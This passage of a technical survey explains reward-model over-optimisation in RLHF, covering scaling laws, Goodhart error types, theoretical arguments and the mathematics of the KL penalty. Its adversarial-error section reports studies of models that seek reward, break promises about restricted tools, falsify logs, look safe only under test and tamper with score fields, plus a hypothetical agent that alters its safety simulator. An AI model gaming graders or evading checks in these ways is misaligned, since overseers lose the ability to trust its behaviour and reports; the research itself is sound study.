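The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the gold model and much smaller Qwen models as proxies. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the team drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which the best-of-n gold score peaked. They then tested which function of M best described the height of the peak. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. With noise-free labels, √(log M) was also the best fit for the larger proxies, explaining between 97.0% and 98.9% of the variation. Replacing best-of-n with a reweighting of the same responses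 that imitates KL-penalised training made almost no difference.

These results firmly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M, because the two are nearly linear functions of each other over this range. When the team added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels, the fits dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy.

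Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, and a developer who trains for longer on the same comparisons soon stops gaining. The bound limits how good the best policy can be. It levels off but does not fall, so it does not explain why a policy gets worse as it keeps optimising its proxy. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and used no human labels, and they name both as next steps.

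### Predicting the human gain in advance

All the laws so far describe curves that someone has already measured. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the gain in human ratings before any optimisation takes place. Their method, PACE, needs a few hundred outputs that have a proxy score and at least two human ratings each. For a small KL divergence K, the predicted gain is

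A√K + B × K.

With d = √K, this formula has the same form as the best-of-n law, but here it comes from an expansion around K = 0, and the coefficients come from the ratings. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human scores times σ, the standard deviation of the human scores. A perfect proxy would have A = √2 × σ, which gives σ√(2K), the upper bound from Aouad and colleagues. B corrects for what happens among outputs with extreme proxy scores. A negative B means returns are already diminishing.

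The researchers tested the forecast on existing ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items, then gave more weight to high-scoring items among the other 70% and measured how much the average human rating rose. For the summaries, where one rater's scores served as the proxy for the others', the average gain at K = 0.10 was 0.215 rating points. The forecast missed by 0.017 on average, or by 0.031 without the B term. Including the B term brought a similar improvement for the translations but made little difference for the stories.

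The researchers checked the forecast only over a tiny range, up to K = 0.10. Picking the better of two responses already reaches 0.19 nats, and the peaks in the other experiments are at several nats. PACE does not predict the eventual fall, and Choi and colleagues caution against reading a negative B as a sign that one is coming.

They also tested the forecast on actual training, using DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model and a second reward model as the judge. The trained policies achieved about half of the gain that ideal reweighting would have given at the same KL divergence. The forecast's average error was 0.017, hardly better than the 0.021 from predicting no gain. For now, the method can show whether a proxy is worth following at first, which is useful when ratings are cheap but training is expensive.

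### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

A gold model differs from a labeller in ways that could distort the curve. Its scores are consistent, whereas a labeller can get tired or contradict earlier judgements. It is also a neural network trained much like the proxy, so the two may share mistakes, and a shared mistake does not lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility. Their gold model also had oddities, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge.

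Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that this imitates real situations where human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture. Aouad and colleagues went further by taking the gold model and the proxies from different model families. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic judges instead of people, partly because human evaluation is too slow to keep up with a training run. Its own more realistic test also used a synthetic judge, GPT-4o.

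Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative check in *AlpacaFarm*, repeating the same experiment with three kinds of judge. They trained reward models on each kind of judge's preferences between a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, then optimised against these reward models with PPO, best-of-n and fine-tuning on the best-of-n answers. The same kind of judge that had supplied the preferences then compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model.

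When crowdworkers did both jobs, the win rate rose and then fell. When a single GPT-4 prompt did both, the win rate did not fall, and drawing 1,024 samples looked much better than PPO, which the human data contradicted. The prompt still agreed with the majority of human labellers 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). Agreement with people therefore did not guarantee that the judge would reproduce the rise and fall.

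The judges' consistency seems to have made the difference. Dubois and colleagues found that a single judge's verdict departed from the majority of three other verdicts at a rate of 0.35 for people and 0.10 for GPT-4. When they built a noisier substitute judge from 13 different prompts and models and reversed a quarter of its verdicts at random, the true score again rose and then fell. Noisy labels produce a worse reward model, which is presumably over-optimised sooner.

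Label noise isn't necessary for over-optimisation, though, since the gold score also fell in the original gold-model experiment, where the labels had no noise. That experiment also used proxies smaller than the gold model and optimised further. The comparison does suggest that a perfectly consistent gold model makes over-optimisation look milder than it would be with human labels, so a peak found this way is probably an optimistic estimate of how far a developer should optimise.

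For problems with checkable answers, the true score is whether the answer is right, so no gold model or labeller is needed to measure it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as the number of samples grows.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this happens. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed proxy scores. Accuracy rises and then falls if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

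n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the formula gives about 260 samples. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, it gives about 7. The formula is an approximation for large n, and the point where the top scores are equal may not be exactly where accuracy peaks. But it explains why a reward model can do well on the usual test, picking the better of two answers, and still be poor at picking the best of a thousand. Going from one sample to two helps whenever a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, but the outcome for large n depends on the few wrong answers that the proxy scores highest.

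## Why the true score falls: kinds of error in a proxy

Every proxy has errors, but only some kinds can make the true score fall. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, which often occur together. In a regressional effect, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. In an extremal effect, optimisation reaches outputs where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In a causal effect, someone raises the proxy score without advancing the goal. In an adversarial effect, an agent with its own aims exploits the proxy.

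### Regressional error: noise in the proxy

In the simplest case, the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise. A response at the top of the proxy's ranking is probably good, but it has probably also had a lucky error. Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of its score is real. If the true score X and the noise Z are independent and normally distributed, then among responses with proxy score p

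average X = mean of X + (p − mean of X − mean of Z) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Suppose that X and Z both average zero, and that the variance is 1 for the true score and ¼ for the noise. The fraction is then 1/1.25, so on average 80% of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true score, and a response with a proxy score of 3 has an average true score of 2.4. If we pick the response with the highest proxy score out of 1,000, its proxy score averages 3.62 and its true score 2.90. With a perfect proxy, the true score would average 3.24, so the noise reduces the attainable gain by only about a tenth.

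The true score can't fall under these assumptions, because the fraction is always positive. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of the true score, the true score would rise by a tenth as much as the proxy. Regressional error therefore makes a proxy overstate progress, but it does not by itself cause over-optimisation as defined earlier. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately when the noise is confined to a narrow range rather than normal. Because their gold scores did fall, they conclude that either the noise didn't meet these assumptions, as would be the case if it were heavy-tailed, or there was another kind of error.

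Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four, because no inexact measure can avoid it.

### Extremal error: outputs unlike the training data

A reward model learns from a limited range of outputs, and optimisation moves the policy beyond that range. One danger is that the proxy has learned only a simplified version of the true relationship. Suppose the quality of an answer with L tokens is L/100 − (L/200)², which rises up to 200 tokens and then falls. If every answer in the training comparisons has between 20 and 100 tokens, the straight line 0.05 + 0.007 × L fits their quality to within 0.04.

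| Length in tokens | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 2.15 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 2.85 |

If we tested this proxy on new answers of ordinary length, we would find almost nothing wrong with it. But a policy that maximises it will keep lengthening its answers past the best length until they are worthless.

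Alternatively, the relationship itself may change at some point, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, and no number of readings from calmer days can show how its readings relate to damage in a storm. A more flexible model might have detected the curve in the example above from short answers alone, but detecting a change in regime requires data from beyond the point where the relationship changes. The pixel sum in the search for thick 3s failed in this way, since it tracks thickness only while the image still contains a digit.

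Gao and colleagues expect extremal error to be the main cause of the fall in their gold scores, and attribute most of the β term in their fitted laws to it. This would explain why larger reward models, which presumably extrapolate better, had smaller values of β. But the attribution is an interpretation of the curves, as they ran no experiment to separate extremal error from the other kinds.

### Causal error: features that accompany quality

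A feature can predict quality without contributing to it. Gao and colleagues imagine that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model trained on such answers may learn to reward length, and a policy can then get more reward by adding words that carry no information.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example, a teacher changes pupils' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. In a subtler example, scores on two tests are correlated because both depend partly on general test-taking skill. If a teacher drills that skill until all the pupils have it, scores on both tests may rise. But the remaining differences between pupils come from other causes, so a high score on one test becomes a weaker sign of a high score on the other.

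Causal error can occur even when the original measurements are correct. For example, someone who measures wind speeds accurately and then builds many windmills at the windiest site may slow the wind there.

Length can be an extremal or a causal problem. If it is extremal, lengthening a 50-token answer improves it, and problems start only at greater lengths. If it is causal, padding does not help at any length. Comparing existing answers cannot settle which it is, because long answers differ from short ones in other ways. The test is to lengthen answers deliberately and check whether people prefer them. Singhal and colleagues came close to this when they trained policies on length alone. The resulting gains suggest that the added length had some use, but they don't show that padding helps, because the extra text may have included useful description.

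Gao and colleagues expect that in their experiments causal error will look much like noise, slowing the rise in the true score without reversing it. That seems right if padding is harmless, but if readers dislike it, the true score will fall once padding is the only way left to raise the proxy score.

### Adversarial error: policies that model their judge

A policy can exploit noise, extrapolation errors or a bias towards length in the proxy without modelling the process that scores it. Adversarial effects come from agents that respond to the measure itself. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly apocryphal story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras and eventually left more of them than before. An agent can also act before a regulator selects cases, using a measure equal to the regulator's goal plus an error. If the agent promotes cases in which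 the error and the agent's own goal are both high, the regulator will then pick those cases.

Gao and colleagues use the label more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and in 2022 they considered their models too weak to do so. Models have since become much stronger. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking, which such manipulation would require. The paper defines reward-seeking as forming an idea of what the grader rewards and acting on it, where the grader may be a reward model, a test's scorer or a monitor. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

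Single examples like this don't measure how common the tendency is, and models are often suspicious of claims in a prompt. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed by fine-tuning them on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) while another authority prefers for-loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The competing authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. The measure is

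grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that follows the competing authority has a negative gap. The competing authority is necessary because a model that has information only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it, and write comprehensions to suit them.

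The researchers applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over three matters of coding style, tended to grow during training. Gaps between the other authorities stayed small.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one. A test that involved falsifying regulatory logs gave the same result. Good behaviour in a safety test is weak evidence about such a model, since it may behave well only because it thinks the test rewards honesty.

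To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known habits. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards. That version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A similarly trained version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, but Redwood had also judged that it learned the habit less strongly. The measure does not detect reward hacking itself, because a model can learn to skip difficult software tests by habit, without thinking about reward, and a reward-seeker can behave well if it believes that the grader wants that.

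The trend may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. One failed replication on a different model does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking.

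Theory gives a reason to expect such differences. Reward reinforces whatever behaviour earned it, and a narrow habit can earn as much as reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that. In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to win this competition, even if it is very rare at the start. A simple example suggests why. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on one kind earns reward in 1% of episodes, while reward-seeking can earn it in all of them.

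Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real training runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. If so, developers who broaden training to make models more capable may also make them more reward-seeking.

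These results weaken the 2022 assumption but do not show that models now manipulate reward models. The o3 versions complied with their supposed graders' preferences, which is not the same as deceiving a grader. The study did not track a true score during optimisation, so it is unclear how reward-seeking would change the true score's rise and fall.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports behaviour closer to manipulation. In four controlled environments, language models learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests, to overclaim that their answers were correct, to copy text that scored well on an automatic metric, or to tamper with an exposed score field. In some cases normal performance stayed level or improved as the shortcuts became more common, so a developer waiting for the true score to fall would miss the problem.

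### The omitted-feature argument

The four kinds of error describe how a particular proxy can fail. Several theoretical papers argue that nearly any proxy will fail if an agent optimises it hard enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, start from four premises:

1. People value several attributes of the world, and want more of each.
2. The proxy rewards only some of these attributes.
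3. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
4. The agent keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can.

The agent therefore eventually takes resources away from the omitted attributes until they reach their minimum. Suppose two attributes, a and b, share two units of a resource, people's utility is log a + log b, and the proxy is a alone. At a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, utility is −0.29. As the agent increases a, utility rises to 0 when the two are equal, then falls back to −0.29 at a = 1.5 and to −3.9 at a = 1.99. Utility falls without limit as b approaches zero.

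Whether there is a loss depends on the premises, and its size depends on the utility function. If utility were a + b, the same reallocation would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions for utility to become arbitrarily low.

Premise 3 is plausible for short texts, because words that flatter the reader take up space that could have held information. It is less plausible for attributes such as accuracy and politeness, because improving one need not worsen the other. Premise 2 is less clear-cut for a reward model than for a hand-written score. The reward model takes the whole response as input and is trained on people's overall judgements, so it may give a feature too little weight without omitting it.

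The paper also describes two solutions. The agent can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, or people can revise the proxy as its effects become apparent. Gao and colleagues note that the paper's toy environments produce curves very similar to their own. This similarity supports the argument as an account of extremal error, although other mechanisms can produce a similar shape.

### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

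In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy unhackable if switching from one available policy to another never raises the average proxy score while lowering the average true score.

A proxy can rank every response correctly and still give a higher average score to a policy that is worse on the true score. Suppose responses A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy gives them 2, 1.5 and 0. Switching from a policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time to one that always gives B raises the average proxy score from 1.2 to 1.5 but lowers the average true score from 1.2 to 1.

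The general proof uses the fact that a policy's average score is a weighted sum. The weights are the probabilities of the responses or, in a task with many steps, how often the policy takes each action in each state. If these weights can vary freely by small amounts, some change raises one sum and lowers the other unless the two sums rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. An unhackable proxy is therefore either equivalent to the true objective or useless. If only a finite number of policies are available, other unhackable proxies exist. In the example, if a policy must always give the same response, only three policies are available, and the proxy ranks them correctly.

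A hackable proxy makes over-optimisation possible but not certain, because the result concerns any pair of policies, including pairs that training would never move between. In the example, the policy with the highest proxy score always gives A, and it also has the highest true score. Whether over-optimisation occurs depends on the path that optimisation takes.

### The geometric account of the rise and fall

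*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) treats each policy as a point in a space of visit frequencies. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and the proxy and the true objective each point in a fixed direction. Moving in the proxy's direction raises the true score as long as the angle between the movement and the true objective is less than 90 degrees. When optimisation reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow that side, and the angle can then exceed 90 degrees.

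A model that chooses among three answers shows how this works.

| Answer | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | 3 | 1 |
| Plain | 2 | 2 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 |

At first the model gives each answer a third of the time, so its true score averages 1. The proxy's direction is 49 degrees from the true objective's. Following it moves probability from nonsense mostly to the padded answer and slightly to the plain one. When the nonsense is gone, the mixture is 60% padded and 40% plain, and the true score has reached 1.4. The only way to raise the proxy further is to replace plain answers with padded ones. This direction is 120 degrees from the true objective's, so the true score falls back to 1.

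The proxy overrated padding throughout. At first this hardly mattered, because there was still nonsense to remove, and removing it improved both scores. This may be why over-optimisation so often begins with a real improvement. Training a language model does not follow straight lines like these. If the model instead reweights the three answers exponentially by their proxy scores, as KL-penalised training ideally does, the true score still rises and then falls, but smoothly, peaking at about 1.23 and declining towards 1.

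Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most θ, training should stop once the angle between its direction of movement and the proxy exceeds 90° − θ. In the example, training would stop as soon as the nonsense had gone. The rule guarantees that the true score never falls, but it can also stop training that would have kept improving the policy.

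In their experiments, which used small artificial environments, the true score fell in only about a fifth of the runs. For a language model, the space has a dimension for every possible response, and it is hard to see how a developer would get a useful bound on the angle.

### The argument that optimisation ends in catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that sufficiently capable optimisation of a fixed objective tends to end in catastrophe. They doubt that earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, had established that its bad scenarios were hard to avoid. Their own argument has five main premises:

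1. The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.
2. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest average proxy score.
3. An agent that knows nothing does little harm, while a capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal leaves almost nothing of value.
4. The true values of different outcomes are independent of one another and of which outcomes the agent can bring about.
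5. No particular outcome is likely to be attainable.

The third premise rests on the difference between two robots. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world into whatever that network scores highly. Marklund and colleagues call an average result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which lies somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

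They then prove a lower bound on the information that the proxy must contain about the designer's preferences if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits required ≥ (1/a) × KL(V ‖ ε).

Here a is the largest average probability with which a capable agent could produce any one outcome, and ε is slightly above the value left when an agent pursues an arbitrary goal. The KL term is the divergence between two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are V and ε. It grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because the agent usually can't reach that outcome, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

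With V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and a = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, many more than the 300,000 in Aouad and colleagues' largest experiment. But 2.3 million bits is less than a third of a megabyte, and a reward model built on a pretrained language model may already contain far more information than that about what people value. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive totals by assuming that a single outcome, such as the full record of what a software system does, might take terabytes to specify, and that the list would need millions or billions of outcomes.

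The fourth premise, that values are independent, is the weakest. It implies that learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical one, whereas people and neural networks generalise all the time. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value and the agent generalises perfectly within each group. The factor then depends on how likely the agent is to reach some outcome in a given group. They argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But the groups could be broad. If "the electricity grid runs normally and nobody is hurt" were one group, a capable agent could almost always reach it, so *a* would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. The argument therefore depends largely on whether human values divide outcomes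 into a few broad groups or very many narrow ones.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that an electricity company rewards for keeping outages rare and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes. They accept that designers can patch any single failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

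A designer can also reject the first premise and reward actions directly, for example by training the agent to imitate people. But such an agent has no incentive to find solutions that people don't already know, and finding them is much of the reason for building very capable systems.

The second premise suggests another escape, which is to limit how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maximises λ times the average proxy score minus its policy's KL divergence from a mixture of the best uninformed policies. This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with λ in place of 1/β. They prove that for any limit on the number of bits in the proxy, however small, some proxy within that limit and some λ let the agent do better than any uninformed policy, provided that the policies in the mixture sometimes differ in true value. The theorem gives no method for finding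 that λ, and it may not apply to a proxy the designer already has.

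## How the penalty for leaving the reference distribution works

In RLHF, the KL penalty subtracts β from the objective for every nat by which the policy diverges from the reference distribution. A short formula gives the policy that maximises this penalised objective and shows which errors in the proxy the penalty suppresses and which it does not.

### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

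For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = average of r(y) over responses from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Let π* be the distribution on which direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies, now with the constant Z that makes its probabilities sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

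J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum. The objective is lower for every other policy by exactly β × KL(π ‖ π*). *GIST* (2026) uses this identity to choose data for training on a fixed pool of responses. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. But Z cancels when we compare two responses:

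π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

*GARDO* uses this ratio to explain reward hacking. If the reference produces two images equally often and the proxy ranks them wrongly, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often. An output that is rarer under the reference needs a higher proxy score to become as likely as a common one. If it is a million times rarer, its score must be 1.4 points higher with β at 0.1, but only 0.28 points higher with β at 0.02. The penalty therefore protects most against outputs that the reference almost never produces, and does not protect against a mistaken ranking of two equally common ones.

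### An example with three outputs

Suppose a model can give three answers. A is good, B is mediocre, and C is a rare bad answer that the proxy overrates.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Proxy reward | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| True value | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With β = 0.1, the multipliers are exp(5.4) = 221.4 for A, exp(3.6) = 36.6 for B and exp(6.4) = 601.8 for C. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 108.5, 17.9 and 12.0, which add up to Z = 138.5. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.784, 0.130 and 0.087. The mean true value is then 0.82, up from 0.74 under the reference. The same calculation for other values of β gives this table.

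| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| 0.2 | 0.678 | 0.276 | 0.046 | 0.10 | 0.495 | 0.794 |
| 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.130 | 0.087 | 0.32 | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.05 | 0.752 | 0.021 | 0.227 | 0.81 | 0.559 | 0.780 |
| 0.02 | 0.142 | 0.00002 | 0.858 | 3.05 | 0.626 | 0.471 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

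The true value peaks when β is about 0.09. As β falls to that point, most of the probability that moves goes from B to A, and the proxy ranks those two correctly. Once B has almost gone, the policy can raise its proxy reward only by replacing A with C, and C becomes more common than A when β drops below about 0.031.

In general, as 1/β increases, the mean true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the proxy and true scores among the policy's own outputs. The mean proxy reward changes at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy scores, which is never negative. The mean proxy reward therefore cannot fall, but the mean true value falls as soon as the two scores are negatively correlated among the policy's current outputs. Testing the proxy on the reference's outputs would not reveal this, because the covariance there is positive.

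At β = 0.1, the penalty is large enough to make always answering C a poor policy. That policy would get a reward of 0.64 but lose 0.1 × log 50 = 0.39 to the penalty, leaving 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the optimal policy after its own penalty. At β = 0.02, always answering C would lose only 0.08.

### The match with the ELBO

Dividing the RLHF objective by β does not change which policy is best, and it puts the objective in the same form as a VAE's:

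J(π)/β = average of r(y)/β − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

ELBO(x) = average of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

| RLHF | VAE |
|---|---|
| Response y | Code z |
| Reward divided by β | Log-likelihood of the data given the code |
| Reference distribution | Prior |
| Policy | Encoder's distribution over codes |
| Optimal policy π* | True posterior over codes |
| log Z | Log-likelihood of the data, log p(x) |

The gap between J/β and log Z likewise corresponds to the gap between the ELBO and log p(x).

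Training a VAE adjusts the decoder as well as the encoder, which changes the likelihood, while RLHF normally keeps the reward model fixed as the policy trains. RLHF therefore has no counterpart to the degenerate decoders that drive the ELBO up without limit.

### Reading the penalty as Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to give the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that π* has this form, with the reference distribution as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood.

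A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so they assume that rewards are never positive. Subtracting a constant from every reward achieves this without changing π*. In the example, subtracting 0.64 and dividing by a β of 0.1 turns the rewards into −1, −2.8 and 0, whose exponentials are 0.37, 0.06 and 1. One could then sample from π* by drawing answers from the reference and accepting A 37% of the time, B 6% of the time and C always. About 23% of draws would be accepted, in the proportions shown in the table. Korbak and colleagues place methods that filter a model's outputs in the same framework, since filtering and penalised training can target the same posterior.

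Without the penalty, they note, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. They attribute this to the objective rather than the reward, since it would happen even with a perfect reward, as in the example of the wolf pictures. They concede that for a task such as summarisation one might want only the best output, but argue that a full distribution is still useful, for instance for measuring the model's uncertainty.

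The Bayesian reading separates two possible failures, a posterior that is the wrong target and training that does not reach it. But the reward comes from a proxy that Korbak and colleagues acknowledge is fallible, so it is not evidence in the ordinary sense. The formula applies the same factor, exp(r/β), whether the score r is based on thousands of similar comparisons or extrapolates far beyond the data.

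Probability theory does not supply the value of β either. A developer can sharpen π* just by lowering β, without gathering the extra data a Bayesian would need to become more confident. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.02 raises every multiplier to the fifth power, which is like counting the same observation, including its errors, five times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise interprets β as the strength of the update, with a strong penalty producing only a modest update. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also models RLHF as exponential tilting and finds that tilting helps when the reward matches true quality but can amplify the error when the reward does not.

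Korbak and colleagues note that their account did not explain why the average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. The formula for π* gives this result when rewards under the reference are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is σ, tilting raises the mean reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is σ√(2 × KL). Aouad and colleagues derived the same expression as an upper bound. However, a policy partway through training need not follow the formula.

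### Applying the penalty and choosing β

The log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so developers can apply the penalty token by token. Each token's reward includes

−β × log( π(token) / π_ref(token) ),

while the reward model's score typically arrives only with the last token. If β is 0.05 and the policy gives a token three times its reference probability, choosing that token costs 0.055 points. A token that the policy has made less likely than before earns a small bonus, but the average over the policy's own choices is never a bonus. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) uses this method with weights of 1 − α on the task reward and α on the log ratio, which is equivalent to β = α/(1 − α). It notes that the reward for a given token changes during training, because it depends on the current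 policy.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* and gave three reasons for it. The penalty encourages varied outputs, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. It was also part of the goal in tasks where the model continued a story in a given style, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

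The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling both β and the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues normalised the reward model so that its scores on the starting model's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1. They then used a β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the story tasks, the team therefore chose a target divergence, 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, and adjusted β during training:

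error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the increase is capped at 2% per update, so doubling β takes 35 updates. The controller keeps the policy near the target distance, but developers still have to choose that distance. Lambert reports that developers who still use the penalty have gone back to a small fixed β, such as the 0.05 in one current open-source training program.

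The choice of β can matter a great deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when OpenAI tuned β for InstructGPT, human ratings were poor at 0 and 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, because β can still determine the divergence at which a run ends.

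Training may also fail to reach π*. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small model and a known reward by sampling many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, the policies earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

DPO builds the reference into its loss through the formula for π*. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the implied lead in reward is

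β × [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ],

and the loss is −log(1 / (1 + exp(−lead))). A policy gets no credit for favouring w if the reference already did so to the same degree. To represent a lead of one point, which corresponds to a 73% preference, the policy has to increase the odds of w over l by a factor of exp(1/β). That is about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and 7.4 when it is 0.5. The first factor sounds enormous, but spread over 50 tokens it is only about 22% per token.

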